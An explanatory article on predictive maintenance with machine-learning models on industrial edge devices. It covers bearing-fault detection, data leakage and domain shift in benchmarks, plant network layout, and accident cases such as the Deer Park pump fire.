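# Safety and security risks of AI-driven predictive maintenance on edge devices in industrial plants

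## How models on edge devices monitor industrial machines

Predictive maintenance schedules work on a machine according to when it is forecast to fail, rather than at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. The forecast is based on condition monitoring, which means measuring a machine's vibration, temperature, current or other signals to judge its health. Technicians have long done this by walking round a plant with a handheld vibration meter. Cheap sensors and small computers now let a plant measure continuously, and machine-learning models interpret much of the data. Many of these models run on edge devices, which are sensors, gateways or controllers on or near the machine, rather than on servers in a data centre.

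Most of the monitored machines rotate, such as pumps, motors, turbines and generators. They matter for safety because many move fuel, steam or chemicals. When a plant relies on a model to identify pumps that need maintenance, an error anywhere between the sensor and the maintenance planner can leave a failing pump running or send workers to open one that has no fault. An attacker who can alter a reading, a model or a device can cause the same errors deliberately.

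Monitoring machines this way is still uncommon. Using Eurostat survey data, OECD's *AI in manufacturing* reports that 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI to optimise production in 2024, a category that includes quality control and autonomous robots as well as predictive maintenance. In the petroleum industry the share was 10.7%. Adoption has probably grown since. Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) show AI use of any kind, across all sectors, rising from 13.5% of EU enterprises in 2024 to about 20% in 2025. These surveys count firms with ten or more employees, not machines. Because larger firms adopt AI more readily, the share of machines monitored this way could be higher than the share of firms.

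### Breakdown, calendar and forecast

The simplest policy is breakdown maintenance, which means running a machine until it fails and then repairing it. This is sensible for a cheap fan with a spare on the shelf. Calendar-based maintenance replaces parts at fixed intervals. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a dairy pilot plant that replaced a rotary valve every year whatever its condition and had no criterion for telling a worn valve from a good one.

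Replacing parts on a fixed schedule discards some good parts and misses some bad ones, because parts do not wear out on schedule. CSB (2023), the US federal board that investigates chemical accidents, examined a pump at a petrochemical storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas. Maintenance staff had taken the pump out of service in December 2018 because it was loud and shaking, and had fitted new bearings and a new seal. The only recurring job for that pump in the planning system was an annual oil change. One of the new bearings failed in March 2019, about three months after it was fitted, so a yearly replacement would have come too late. Predictive maintenance is meant to detect such faults from the machine's own signals, early enough for staff to choose when to stop the machine.

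### From a worn bearing to a work order

Take a pump that an electric motor turns at 1,500 revolutions per minute, or 25 per second. Ball bearings carry its shaft, and in one of them a small pit has formed in the outer ring. Each ball that rolls over the pit strikes a tiny blow. The rate of the blows follows from the bearing's geometry. For *n* balls of diameter *d*, running on a circle of diameter *D* with the shaft turning *f* times a second, it is roughly

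rate = (*n* / 2) × *f* × (1 − *d* / *D*)

With nine balls and a *d*/*D* of 0.2, that gives 90 blows a second.

An accelerometer on the bearing housing converts this motion into a stream of raw acceleration readings. The sensor node in the dairy plant took about 3,420 samples a second on each of three axes, so its data could represent frequencies up to half that rate, about 1,711 Hz. At this stage, the readings have no labels to show which vibrations come from the bearing.

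The next step is feature extraction, in which software, often on the sensor node itself, reduces the raw stream to a few numbers that tend to change when a machine wears. One is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared reading, which measures how strongly the machine shakes overall. Another is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for ordinary random vibration and rises when sharp blows stand out from the background, so it can change before the RMS does. A Fourier transform splits the same stream into its frequencies. Using frames of 1,024 samples, the dairy node could separate frequencies about 3.3 Hz apart, enough to pick out a strong 90 Hz component. Early faults are harder to detect because their blows are faint and mostly make the housing ring at much higher frequencies.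 Mhapsekar and colleagues note that finding early damage in a particular component would require longer frames or further techniques such as envelope analysis, which recovers the rhythm of the blows from the ringing.

The model receives the row of features and outputs a score, a label or an estimate. In the dairy plant, it ran on a palm-sized computer with 4 GB of memory, one step away from the sensor. It can also run on devices with far less memory. In *Signal Processing Optimization in Resource-Limited IoT for Fault Prediction in Rotating Machinery*, Ūselis, Serackis and Pomarnacki (2025) shrank a motor-fault model from 0.42 MB to 0.15 MB to fit it on a microcontroller with 264 KB of working memory.

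A gateway then collects the results from many sensors by cable or radio, adds the time and the machine's identity, and converts them to a format that the plant's other systems accept. In many installations, the model runs on the gateway instead of on the sensor. The gateway sends the results to the plant database, called a historian, which holds years of time-stamped readings from the whole site, including the pump's flow and pressure. Engineers need this context to interpret a rise in vibration, because it may have a different cause if the operators have just increased the flow than if they have changed nothing.

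If the model's output crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Typically, an engineer then looks at the trend and a planner issues a work order for a technician to inspect, repair or replace the bearing. Software can also issue the work order without human review.

Each step passes on less data than it received, so the waveform behind a message such as "pump 12, bearing, high" may no longer exist when a planner reads it. Early errors also carry through to later steps. In 2.3% to 7.3% of the dairy records, depending on the axis, the peak acceleration reached the sensor's limit of about 4 g. The true peaks were higher by an unknown amount, and no later model could recover them.

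### Three kinds of output

For the pump with the pitted bearing, one model might output "0.92, unusual", another "outer-ring bearing fault", and a third "about 400 running hours left". Each type of output needs different data to support it.

An anomaly score measures how far the current signals lie from a reference, usually the machine's own healthy behaviour. One common design is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress healthy readings and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar readings badly, so the difference between the input and the rebuilt version serves as the score. Training needs only healthy data, which every working plant has. However, a high score does not always mean the machine is faulty, because a new product, a colder day or a loose sensor can also raise it.

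A fault classifier identifies which fault a machine has. Ūselis and colleagues trained one on a laboratory motor with deliberately induced faults, using 20,000 examples for each of five fault conditions. It identified the correct condition 94.1% of the time from vibration and 95.5% from motor current. The team acknowledges that the motor ran under a steady load on a quiet bench, so the results are better evidence that the classifier can run on a very cheap chip than that it would work well in a plant. Such a classifier also needs labelled examples of every fault it is meant to recognise, and it will normally assign one of its existing labels to any other fault.

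Remaining useful life (RUL) is the estimated running time or number of cycles left before a machine fails. If the machine will fail at time *T*, its RUL at time *t* is *T* − *t*, and the model has to estimate *T* from the signals so far. This can also be done with little computing power. Ūselis and colleagues cite an RUL estimator for drone batteries that runs on the same microcontroller in under 2 KB of working memory. Training data are harder to get, because the model must learn from records of machines that ran all the way to failure, and well-run plants try to prevent failures. Developers often use simulated data instead. The maintenance model in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) was trained on data from 200 synthetic jet engines, each of which ran from new to failure over 128 to 362 cycles.

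A model's output is a forecast only if it estimates a machine's remaining life or its chance of failure within some period. If the model gives only an anomaly score, a person still has to make the forecast. Mhapsekar and colleagues reserve the term "predictive maintenance" for systems that forecast, and describe their own system as condition monitoring, a step towards predictive maintenance. Vendors and many papers use the term more loosely.

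The dairy system's best model scored 100% accuracy. Because there was no agreed definition of a worn valve, the researchers had labelled any record with an overall RMS of 0.5 or less as anomalous. They then gave the models the same RMS readings as inputs. The perfect score shows that the model recovered the labelling rule, but not whether the rule has anything to do with wear.

### Why the model runs near the machine

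Guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that took effect in July 2026 lists the usual reasons for running AI at the edge: it reduces delay, transmits less data, keeps working when the connection drops, and keeps data on site.

Delay is the weakest of these reasons for a wearing bearing, because a few seconds' wait for a distant server matters little when a fault develops over weeks. Bandwidth is a stronger reason. At two bytes a sample, a stream like the dairy node's comes to about 1.8 GB a day from one machine, while six features sent once a minute come to about 35 KB. A site with several hundred pumps or a poor radio link can send the features but not the full stream. Lost connections also matter at such sites, because a remote pumping station that depends on the cloud has no monitoring during an outage. Keeping data on site is partly a commercial concern, since vibration and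 flow records can reveal how much a plant is producing.

The device still depends on outside systems. The Canadian centre describes edge AI as often hybrid, where developers usually train the model centrally and the device relies on the cloud for new versions, for coordination with other devices, or as a fallback. Training takes more computing power than a gateway has, and it benefits from pooling data on rare failures from many similar machines. Some anomaly detectors learn a machine's normal behaviour on the device itself, but somebody still has to supply and update the learning software.

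*Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* describes how a trained model was delivered to a gateway. The developers exported the model as a 6.1 MB file, with a separate small file of constants for rescaling each sensor reading before it enters the model. Amazon's device-management software on the gateway then downloaded the files from cloud storage. The model produced each prediction in well under a millisecond, but the gateway in this test was a small virtual server of a type Amazon rents out, so the timing may not carry over to a physical gateway in a factory. Whoever controls the cloud storage, or the account that manages the devices, controls what every gateway computes, and this is often a supplier. According to the OECD, fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers developed AI in-house in 2024, and most of those using AI bought or adapted somebody else's.

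### Where the parts sit in the plant's network

A plant's operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers usually describe its layout with the Purdue model, which arranges the parts in levels from the machine up to the business office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, use the Purdue model in their joint guidance on AI in OT to show where AI models tend to run. The pump example fits the levels roughly as follows.

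| Level | What it contains | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | The accelerometer on the bearing housing |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that starts and stops the pump, sometimes with a small anomaly model on it |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen, where an alarm appears |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, and models that use data from many machines |
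| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The planning system that issues the work order |

The guidance places predictive maintenance at level 3, where it uses historian data, and lightweight models for local anomaly detection at level 1. Real installations don't always follow this layout. For example, a battery-powered sensor may send its readings by radio to a gateway with its own mobile connection, which forwards them straight to the supplier's cloud. The readings then leave the plant from level 0 without passing through the levels above it or the firewalls that usually separate them.

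CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data outward from the OT network so that the AI system has no standing access back into it. This works well for sensor readings, but it is harder when the model runs on an edge device, because model updates have to travel into the network.

### Monitoring and protection

A machinery protection system is separate equipment that stops a machine when a measured value passes a fixed limit. On a large turbine or compressor, it typically has its own permanently mounted probes and electronics, wired to a relay that shuts the machine down. It follows a simple rule that shuts the machine down if vibration stays above the limit for longer than a set time, and it uses no training data or model updates.

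A predictive-maintenance model and a protection system may both measure vibration on the same bearing, but they work on different timescales and neither can replace the other. In a fictional planning exercise, CISA and ASD's ACSC set a predictive-maintenance system the goal of detecting generator failures 30 days ahead. A protection system acts in seconds or less to stop damage spreading, when the bearing may already be beyond saving, so it gives planners almost no notice. A model may be offline, out of date or wrong when the shaft fails. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advises operators to work out the worst outcome at every point where edge AI interacts with physical equipment, and to confirm that there is a safe fallback that does not rely on the AI. Where there is none, it recommends independent hardware such as emergency stops or spring-return valves.

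Fixed alarm limits can also miss faults. On the morning of the Deer Park accident, the pump's discharge pressure rose from 80 to 84 psi over about 80 minutes with no change in operation, then fell to 75 psi after the seal failed. The control system's alarm limits for that pressure were 130 and 0 psi, so no alarm sounded. A model of the pump's normal behaviour might have flagged the drift. Nothing measured the pump's vibration, so detecting a change depended on what staff noticed during an inspection walk every two weeks. Smaller pumps often have no protection system, so a model's alarm may be their only automatic warning.

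### What a missed fault and a false alarm can lead to

A missed fault is a developing fault that the model does not report. The result is usually a broken machine and lost production, but it can be much worse, as it was with the Deer Park pump, although no model was involved there. In CSB's reconstruction, the failed bearing left the shaft largely unsupported, and the pump shook until the nuts that held its seal worked loose. The seal came away, and about 8,400 gallons of a naphtha and butane mixture escaped over about 30 minutes before catching fire. The fire burned for three days and spread to most of the tank farm. Nobody was hurt, but the property damage exceeded $150 million. The board concluded that vibration monitoring would probably have raised an alarm in time for operators to stop the pump.

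That conclusion is a judgement about what might have happened, but a similar case suggests there is often time to act. In Energy Institute's *Pump fire due to seal failure*, a pump had vibrated heavily for several days before a bearing failed and the seal let out jet fuel, which ignited on the hot housing. A plant that loses its model's warnings may even be worse off than one that never had a model, if staff have cut back their inspection walks in the meantime. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

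A false alarm is a reported fault on a healthy machine. It leads to an unnecessary shutdown or a bearing replaced too soon, and repeated false alarms distract operators and make them trust later alarms less. False alarms can also lead to injuries, because maintenance is dangerous. CSB's *Incident Reports* (2026) describe a planned job in December 2021 on a pump for molten polymer at a plant in Chester, Virginia. Two days earlier, a colleague had locked and tagged the pump's outlet valve in the open position, and neither maintenance worker checked it. As one of them loosened a safety disc, polymer at 500 degrees Fahrenheit sprayed out and caught fire, and the worker suffered third-degree burns. Chemical Processing's *CSB issues new incident reports, final findings on Pemex, Dow chemical releases* mentions two other accidents, both in 2025, in which workers opened the wrong equipment. None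 of these jobs resulted from a false alarm, but the hazard is the same whether or not a job is needed, so every needless work order adds to the risk of injury.

Opening a healthy machine can also introduce a fault. The CSB could not establish why the new bearing at Deer Park failed so soon, but it found that the terminal had no written procedure for rebuilding pumps and that staff had aligned the pump with a straight edge instead of the dial indicators in the manufacturer's instructions.

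## Why models that test well miss faults in the plant

When maintenance staff at Deer Park fitted new bearings to the pump, no model could have had earlier measurements of them. Plants replace bearings routinely, so a useful model has to find faults in bearings that were not in its training data. But researchers often test their models on the same few bearings they used for training. The models then score close to 100%, which is a poor guide to how many faults they would miss in service. Differences between machines, changes after installation and the limits of small devices also cause models to miss faults, even without an attacker.

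### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Data leakage is a flaw in testing that lets information about the test cases into training, which inflates the score. In bearing diagnosis, it usually comes from the way researchers divide their recordings. For example, a team records a damaged bearing for ten seconds, cuts the recording into short segments, and splits them at random between the training and test sets. Each bearing has its own vibration signature, which depends on small differences in its manufacture, its fit on the shaft and the position of the sensor. A model can learn to associate one bearing's signature with the label "outer-ring fault" and then label that bearing's test segments correctly without having learned anything about outer-ring faults in general.

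Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, demonstrated this with simulated data. They created 48 imaginary bearings, half of them faulty. Three measurements carried weak information about the fault: each averaged 0 on a healthy bearing and 1.5 on a faulty one, with random noise of variance 1. Another 48 measurements each identified a single bearing and had nothing to do with faults. For *N* useful measurements whose averages differ by *A*, the best achievable accuracy is

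accuracy = Φ(*A*√*N* / 2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With *A* = 1.5 and *N* = 3, the limit is 90.3%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, exceeded this limit on fresh samples from its training bearings, which it could do only by recognising them. On unseen bearings, a small decision tree with less capacity to memorise was more accurate once training included at least four bearings. The leaky test therefore favoured the wrong model.

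The flaw is widespread. Vieira and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2008 to 2020 in which 40 of the 41 that used bearing data from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), the field's most popular test set, were exposed to this bias. In another review they cite, only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 used rigorous splits. The team also checked 18 papers from 2025, ten of them picked at random from one leading journal. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. None described a split by bearing. The 17 papers that explained their method all reported scores above 97%, and five reported 100%.

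Splitting the data by operating condition is less strict than it looks, because although the model is tested at a motor load absent from its training data, the bearings and their signatures are usually the same. Several earlier studies had switched to splitting by bearing and found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60%. However, holding some bearings back for the test also left fewer for training, which could by itself have made the model worse.

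To remove this doubt, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained neural network fixed and changed only the test recordings. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen recording with a fault higher than a randomly chosen one without a fault. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The table shows their averages across fault types for networks that took the raw vibration signal as input.

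| Dataset | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in a new condition | Held-back ends of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn University | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| CWRU | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |

The networks scored almost perfectly on familiar Paderborn bearings but did little better than guessing on unfamiliar ones. The CWRU result is even more striking, because each network trained on only three recordings, one for each type of fault, and still scored 100% on those three bearings at other loads. The gap is smaller in the Ottawa data, where the "new condition" is a more severe stage of damage. The Ottawa team also recorded every bearing both healthy and damaged, so a bearing's identity is less useful for predicting its label.

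Better preparation of the signal closed only part of the gap. When the Paderborn networks received the envelope spectrum, which shows how often the blows repeat, their score on unseen bearings rose from 54.3% to 77.0%. In separate tests, the team tuned each type of model, and its best averages on unseen bearings were 93.1% for Ottawa, 85.1% for CWRU and 79.6% for Paderborn. Even the tuned Paderborn model would have been hard to use, because at a setting that caught 90% of outer-ring faults, it also falsely flagged 60% of the recordings without one.

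In all four datasets tested, models scored higher when they were trained on more bearings, even though the total number of training samples stayed about the same. A plant that wants a better model should therefore record additional bearings before it records the same ones for longer.

The size of the gap is still disputed. A few studies report strong results on unseen Paderborn bearings, including 98.3% accuracy in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues followed the published splits and could not reproduce those results. Some newer work has adopted their stricter approach, including *FreqCondNorm* (2026), which keeps all data from one run on the same side of the split. The dataset can also limit what any split can test. CWRU contains only one pair of healthy bearings, so *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) treats its CWRU scores as evidence about new operating conditions,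 not new bearings.

Forecasts of remaining useful life have a similar problem. Developers usually cut a machine's history into overlapping windows, and if each window starts one reading after the last, neighbouring windows share all but one reading. Shuffling the windows before splitting them puts near-copies of the training data into the test data. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, found that a model that judged the stage of wear with 20% to 60% accuracy could score 99.9% when the data was split carelessly. They avoided this by cutting each history into blocks before making the windows, and keeping each block on one side of the split. Their model then scored 84.1% on simulated jet engines. Different blocks from the same engine could still fall on both sides, so the score may be lower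 for an engine that was not in the training data.

Plants rarely record which bearing produced which reading, so Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data into training and test sets by sensor instead, or by groups of neighbouring sensors, since a sensor can also pick up vibration from nearby bearings. If the model is meant for machines it has never monitored, the test has to use machines that contributed no training data.

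### Between machines, speeds and loads

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Testing on unseen bearings in one laboratory rig removes the leakage but leaves the motor, mounting, sensor and often the speed unchanged. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026) used CWRU and Paderborn data to change these factors separately and tested eight kinds of model on each change.

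They scored the models by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of real cases that it detects. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a model cannot score well by doing well only on the most common class. With the three or four classes used here, guessing would score roughly 0.25 to 0.33.

| Dataset | What differs between training and test | Best macro-F1 |
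|---|---|---|
| CWRU | Motor load, with a slight change of speed | 1.000 |
| CWRU | Size of the damage, and so the bearing | 0.512 |
| CWRU | Sampling rate, from 12 to 48 kHz | 0.363 |
| Paderborn | Operating condition, including a lower speed | 0.537 |
| Paderborn | Artificial damage in training, damage from use in the test | 0.637 |
| Paderborn | Bearing | 0.355 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence because the training and test data come from the same bearings, running at similar speeds (1,750 to 1,797 revolutions per minute in training and 1,730 in testing). The Paderborn operating-condition test also used the same bearings for both, but the speed fell from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, and the best score was 0.537.

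Changes in speed are difficult for a model because they alter only part of the signal. If the pump from the earlier example slows from 25 to 15 revolutions per second, the pit in its outer ring produces 54 blows a second instead of 90, but the housing still rings at the same frequencies. A window of fixed duration also covers fewer revolutions. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy on CWRU but a collapse on another public dataset at a speed not used in training. It suggests measuring windows in revolutions instead of seconds.

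Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, found the same pattern beyond bearings. They tested models on seven tasks, including faults in a hydraulic system and wear in an electromechanical axis, a motor-driven unit that moves a load back and forth. With random splits, every model was nearly perfect on five of the seven. When they held out a whole operating condition or device, only a few models stayed nearly perfect, and on only two tasks. For the axis, the models used sound to classify a unit's wear into one of five stages. On a unit they had not trained on, their accuracy fell almost to chance.

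Training on many machines has not solved the problem so far. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained on ten public bearing datasets and built around a language model with about three billion parameters. The model also received a description of each bearing's geometry, speed and load. It scored 99.4% on a random split of the combined data. When the team trained it on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset, its accuracy at naming the fault fell to between 20% and 63%.

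The model did better at the simpler task of telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, scoring 63% to 91% on unseen machines. However, these figures overstate its ability. About 71% of the samples in the team's pooled test set came from faulty bearings, so a program that always answered "faulty" would have scored 71% on it.

New speeds and loads on familiar rigs caused smaller but irregular losses in accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 80% in most of these tests and fell to about 54% in the worst. Zou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to speeds and loads outside the range of the training data, where the machine may start to resonate in new ways. Their results only partly fit this explanation. On a rig that ran at ten speeds from 20 to 80 revolutions per second, the lowest accuracy they list was 57%, at 40 revolutions per second. A plant therefore cannot assume that a model is reliable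 at every speed between the slowest and fastest in its training data.

All these bearing datasets come from test rigs. Sensors on a working pump also pick up vibration from neighbouring machines and turbulence in the fluid, and the load changes during the measurement. The studies do not measure how much performance drops from rig to factory, but the drop could well be larger than from one rig to another.

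### How much adaptation recovers

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a new machine or condition. The most common kind needs no labels from the new machine. It trains on labelled data from the old machine and unlabelled data from the new one, and minimises

*L* = *L*(classification) + *λ* × *L*(alignment)

The classification term penalises wrong answers on the old machine. The alignment term penalises statistical differences between the network's internal representations of the two machines' data, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. If the alignment works, the network represents readings from the new machine much like the old machine's readings, which the classifier was trained on.

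Knap and Jachymczyk (2026) tested two such methods in *Reducing Negative Transfer in Domain Adaptation for Vibration Fault Diagnosis*. When the speed of the Paderborn rig fell from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, a network that used frequency spectra improved from a macro-F1 of 0.225 to 0.429 with adaptation, a large gain but still a poor result. In other cases adaptation lowered the score. A network that used spectrograms, which show how the spectrum changes over time, fell from 0.777 to 0.708 when adapted from an unloaded CWRU motor to a fully loaded one. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

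A plant without labelled faults from the new machine cannot directly detect such harm. Knap and Jachymczyk tested an automatic safeguard that monitored the model's confidence on the new data and restored an earlier version when confidence fell and alignment stopped improving. It helped slightly in one case. In two others, both on CWRU, its intervention made the result worse than adaptation without it. Confidence is a poor substitute for labels because a model can become more confident as its accuracy falls.

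Results that Zou and colleagues cite from an earlier benchmark support this. Seven methods designed for new operating conditions averaged between 57.0% and 72.2% on Paderborn data, while ordinary training averaged 71.2%. Zou and colleagues' own much larger model reached 82.8%, although the two studies divided the conditions slightly differently.

Alignment also suits laboratory data better than plant data. Benchmark recordings from the new machine contain the same mixture of faults as those from the old one, but a recently installed or repaired machine in a plant usually supplies only healthy readings. Aligning these with a training set with many fault readings can push them towards the fault classes.

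Goodarzi and Schütze (2025), in *Practical Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Industrial Condition Monitoring by Leveraging Normal-Class Data*, designed a method for this situation. It detects that the data have shifted and adjusts the model using only healthy readings from the new machine. They report an average AUROC above 99% across six datasets, including transfers between units of the electromechanical axis on which the models in the earlier study had failed. The two results are not directly comparable, since the earlier study measured accuracy over five stages of wear. Still, this is the most encouraging evidence for plants, because the method needs only data they have. The machine must be healthy during the adjustment, however, because the model may otherwise learn an existing fault as part of normal operation.

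A few labelled faults from the new machine can help a lot. With five labelled samples for each fault in up to three operating conditions, the model of Zou and colleagues went from 20% to 96% on one dataset and reached between 57% and 100% across all ten datasets. The procedure allowed those samples to come from the same bearings as the test recordings, so some of the gain may be leakage. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained on one rig and given only a new final classifier for each target. It scored 92.8% on CWRU but 79.7% on a large slewing bearing, the type that lets a crane or turbine turn on its base.

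Adjusting a model to one machine can also make it less accurate on another. In *Evaluation of Input Presentation in Transfer Learning for Bearing Fault Detection*, Berenji, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) moved models between three bearing datasets. After further training, nearly all the models became accurate on the new data, but many lost accuracy on the original data, some severely. A supplier that retrains one shared model for a new customer's pumps therefore needs to test it again on the old customers' pumps. The study also found that, before any further training, accuracy on the new dataset differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on how the team prepared the signal.

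### Too few failures to learn from

Berenji and colleagues blame the limited use of these models in industry largely on scarce and poorly labelled fault data. When a machine fails, there may be no record of exactly which part broke or when the damage began. Researchers therefore damage parts themselves. The CWRU team used electrical discharges to cut pits between 0.18 and 0.71 mm across in its bearings. These pits have a regular shape, while damage from use can spread and change as the bearing runs. In the Paderborn test in the table above, models trained on artificial damage scored only 0.637 on damage that had developed during operation.

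A dataset can contain many samples but few failures. Vieira and colleagues' Ottawa test set had up to 240 one-second segments, but these came from 24 recordings of eight bearings, and many segments were nearly alike. They also used eleven Paderborn bearings with naturally developed faults, but left out three more with damage on both the inner and outer rings because three were too few for training and testing.

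Combined faults matter in practice because damage in one part of a bearing can spread to another. A conventional classifier trained without examples of combined faults can only label such a bearing with one of its faults or as healthy. Vieira and colleagues instead used a separate yes-or-no detector for each type of fault, so the detectors together can report two faults at once. On a Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST) dataset, removing the combined faults from training lowered the detectors' average AUROC from 80.5% to 74.8%. They still did better than the conventional classifier on inner-ring and ball faults.

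For RUL models, even the labels may be guesses. Shamim and colleagues used a well-known NASA recording of bearings running to failure, which has no measurement of when the damage began. They therefore set the remaining life at reading *i* of *n* to

RUL = 125 × (1 − *i* / *n*)

and called the first 55% of the run healthy and the last 20% the most advanced stage of wear. If the damage really began at 90% of the run, much of the data labelled as worn came from a healthy bearing. With only one run, a model can also score well by learning how far the recording has progressed, and that knowledge is useless for a bearing that wears at a different rate.

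### Changes after installation

Drift is domain shift that builds up over time as machines, sensors or processes change. Some of these changes happen in an afternoon. A technician may replace a bearing with one that wasn't in the model's training data, or move a sensor to reach a bolt and put it back at a slightly different angle. If the new mounting passes on only 70% of the vibration, a fault has to shake the machine 1.43 times as hard as before to cross the same alarm threshold. The opposite change, such as a stiffer mounting, can cause false alarms on a healthy machine.

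Process changes are harder to trace because maintenance staff may not hear about them. Operators may run a pump faster or switch it to a thicker fluid, creating a speed or load that the training data did not cover. An anomaly detector will often raise an alarm, but a fault classifier may keep giving wrong answers with high confidence.

Many systems cope with gradual change by recalculating the normal level from recent data, which can hide a slow fault. Suppose a system compares each day's vibration with the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm at 1.5 times that average. If a fault makes the vibration grow by 1% a day, the average grows with it, and each new reading is only about 1.16 times the average. The vibration doubles every ten weeks and no alarm sounds. A second comparison, with a fixed reference taken when staff knew the machine was healthy, would catch the fault. An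 attacker who can influence the readings can exploit the same weakness.

There is little direct evidence on long-term drift. Knap and colleagues list sensor ageing, missing channels and drift over time among the conditions their benchmark does not yet cover. The tests on unseen bearings and speeds give some indication of how a repair or a process change can affect a model, but not of how quickly a model decays over several years in a plant.

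### What the edge device takes away

Laboratory rigs record vibration continuously over a cable, at 12,000 to almost 100,000 samples a second. A battery-powered sensor in a plant may sample more slowly, record only at intervals and send its data wirelessly, so evidence of a fault can be missing from the data the model receives.

The first limit is the sensor's sampling rate. A sensor sampled at 1 kHz cannot represent vibration above 500 Hz, half its sampling rate. Vieira and colleagues found that most of the relevant vibration in the artificially damaged Paderborn bearings lay between 500 Hz and 10 kHz, all above this sensor's limit. The dairy plant's sensor, with its limit of about 1,711 Hz, would cover roughly the lowest eighth of that band. A 1 kHz sensor could still detect the pump bearing's 90 blows a second once they are strong, but not the higher-frequency ringing that marks an early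 fault.

Vibration above half the sampling rate shows up at a false lower frequency unless a filter removes it before sampling. At 1,000 samples a second, ringing at 2,950 Hz produces the same readings as vibration at 50 Hz, which an engineer could easily mistake for electrical interference. In a better design, the device samples quickly for a short time, calculates how often the impacts repeat and sends only that result, although each measurement then takes more energy.

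A model can also fail because a replacement sensor samples faster than the old one. In the 12-to-48 kHz test, Knap and colleagues did not convert the recordings to a common rate, and each window held 2,048 samples. A window therefore covered 171 milliseconds in training and 43 in the test. The network receives only the sample values, so ringing at 3,000 Hz in the test looks the same as ringing at 750 Hz in training. The best macro-F1 was 0.363, close to guessing among three faults. Resampling the signal would remove much of this mismatch, but only if somebody notices that the sampling rate has changed.

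Measuring at intervals saves battery power but leaves gaps in the data. A sensor that took a reading every six hours would have had a 22% chance of taking one during the 80-minute pressure rise at Deer Park. Slow faults allow more time for readings, but some show only under heavy load. If a pump is heavily loaded for a tenth of the time and the sensor takes four readings a day at random times, there is a 28% chance that three days pass without a reading under heavy load.

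Radio links lose some of the sensor data. A frame of 1,024 two-byte readings needs 21 packets of 100 bytes. If each packet has a 1% chance of being lost, about 19% of the frames arrive incomplete. If software joins the remaining pieces, the signal jumps suddenly at the gap, which can look like an impact from a damaged bearing. Filling the gap with zeros lowers the measured vibration and can hide a real fault, while discarding the frame lengthens the time between measurements. A short message with a few features fits in one packet and avoids most of these problems. The system still has to report missing messages, or a machine whose sensor has a flat battery will appear healthy.

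Storing readings in too few bits can erase a weak signal. An 8-bit reading has 256 possible values, so a range of plus or minus 16 g is divided into steps of 32 / 256 = 0.125 g. If a fault adds vibration of 0.02 g to an otherwise quiet signal, the readings can round to the same value with or without the fault. In a noisier signal, background vibration can move the readings across several steps, and a long average can then recover some of the pattern. But rounding also adds an error, typically about 0.036 g, which is larger than the vibration from the fault.

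With 16 bits, the steps over the same range shrink to about 0.0005 g. The designer could instead keep eight bits and narrow the range to ±2 g, which gives steps of about 0.016 g. Strong vibration would then exceed the sensor's range, as it did in the dairy plant even with a 4 g range.

Developers use eight-bit arithmetic inside the model because it cuts the memory for a network's parameters to a quarter of what ordinary 32-bit numbers need. The main network that Vieira and colleagues tested has about 172,000 parameters, which need 688 KB in 32-bit form and 172 KB in 8-bit form. Only the 8-bit version could fit in the 264 KB of working memory on the microcontroller described earlier, with space left for intermediate results. The three-billion-parameter model of Zou and colleagues would need about 3 GB even in 8-bit form.

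To convert a network to 8-bit values, developers run sample data through it, note the range of values at each stage, and divide that range into 256 steps. If all the samples come from healthy machines, the range may be too narrow for a fault. For example, if the highest value from the healthy samples was 2, a value of 5 from a faulty machine becomes 2, which shrinks the difference that should have raised the alarm.

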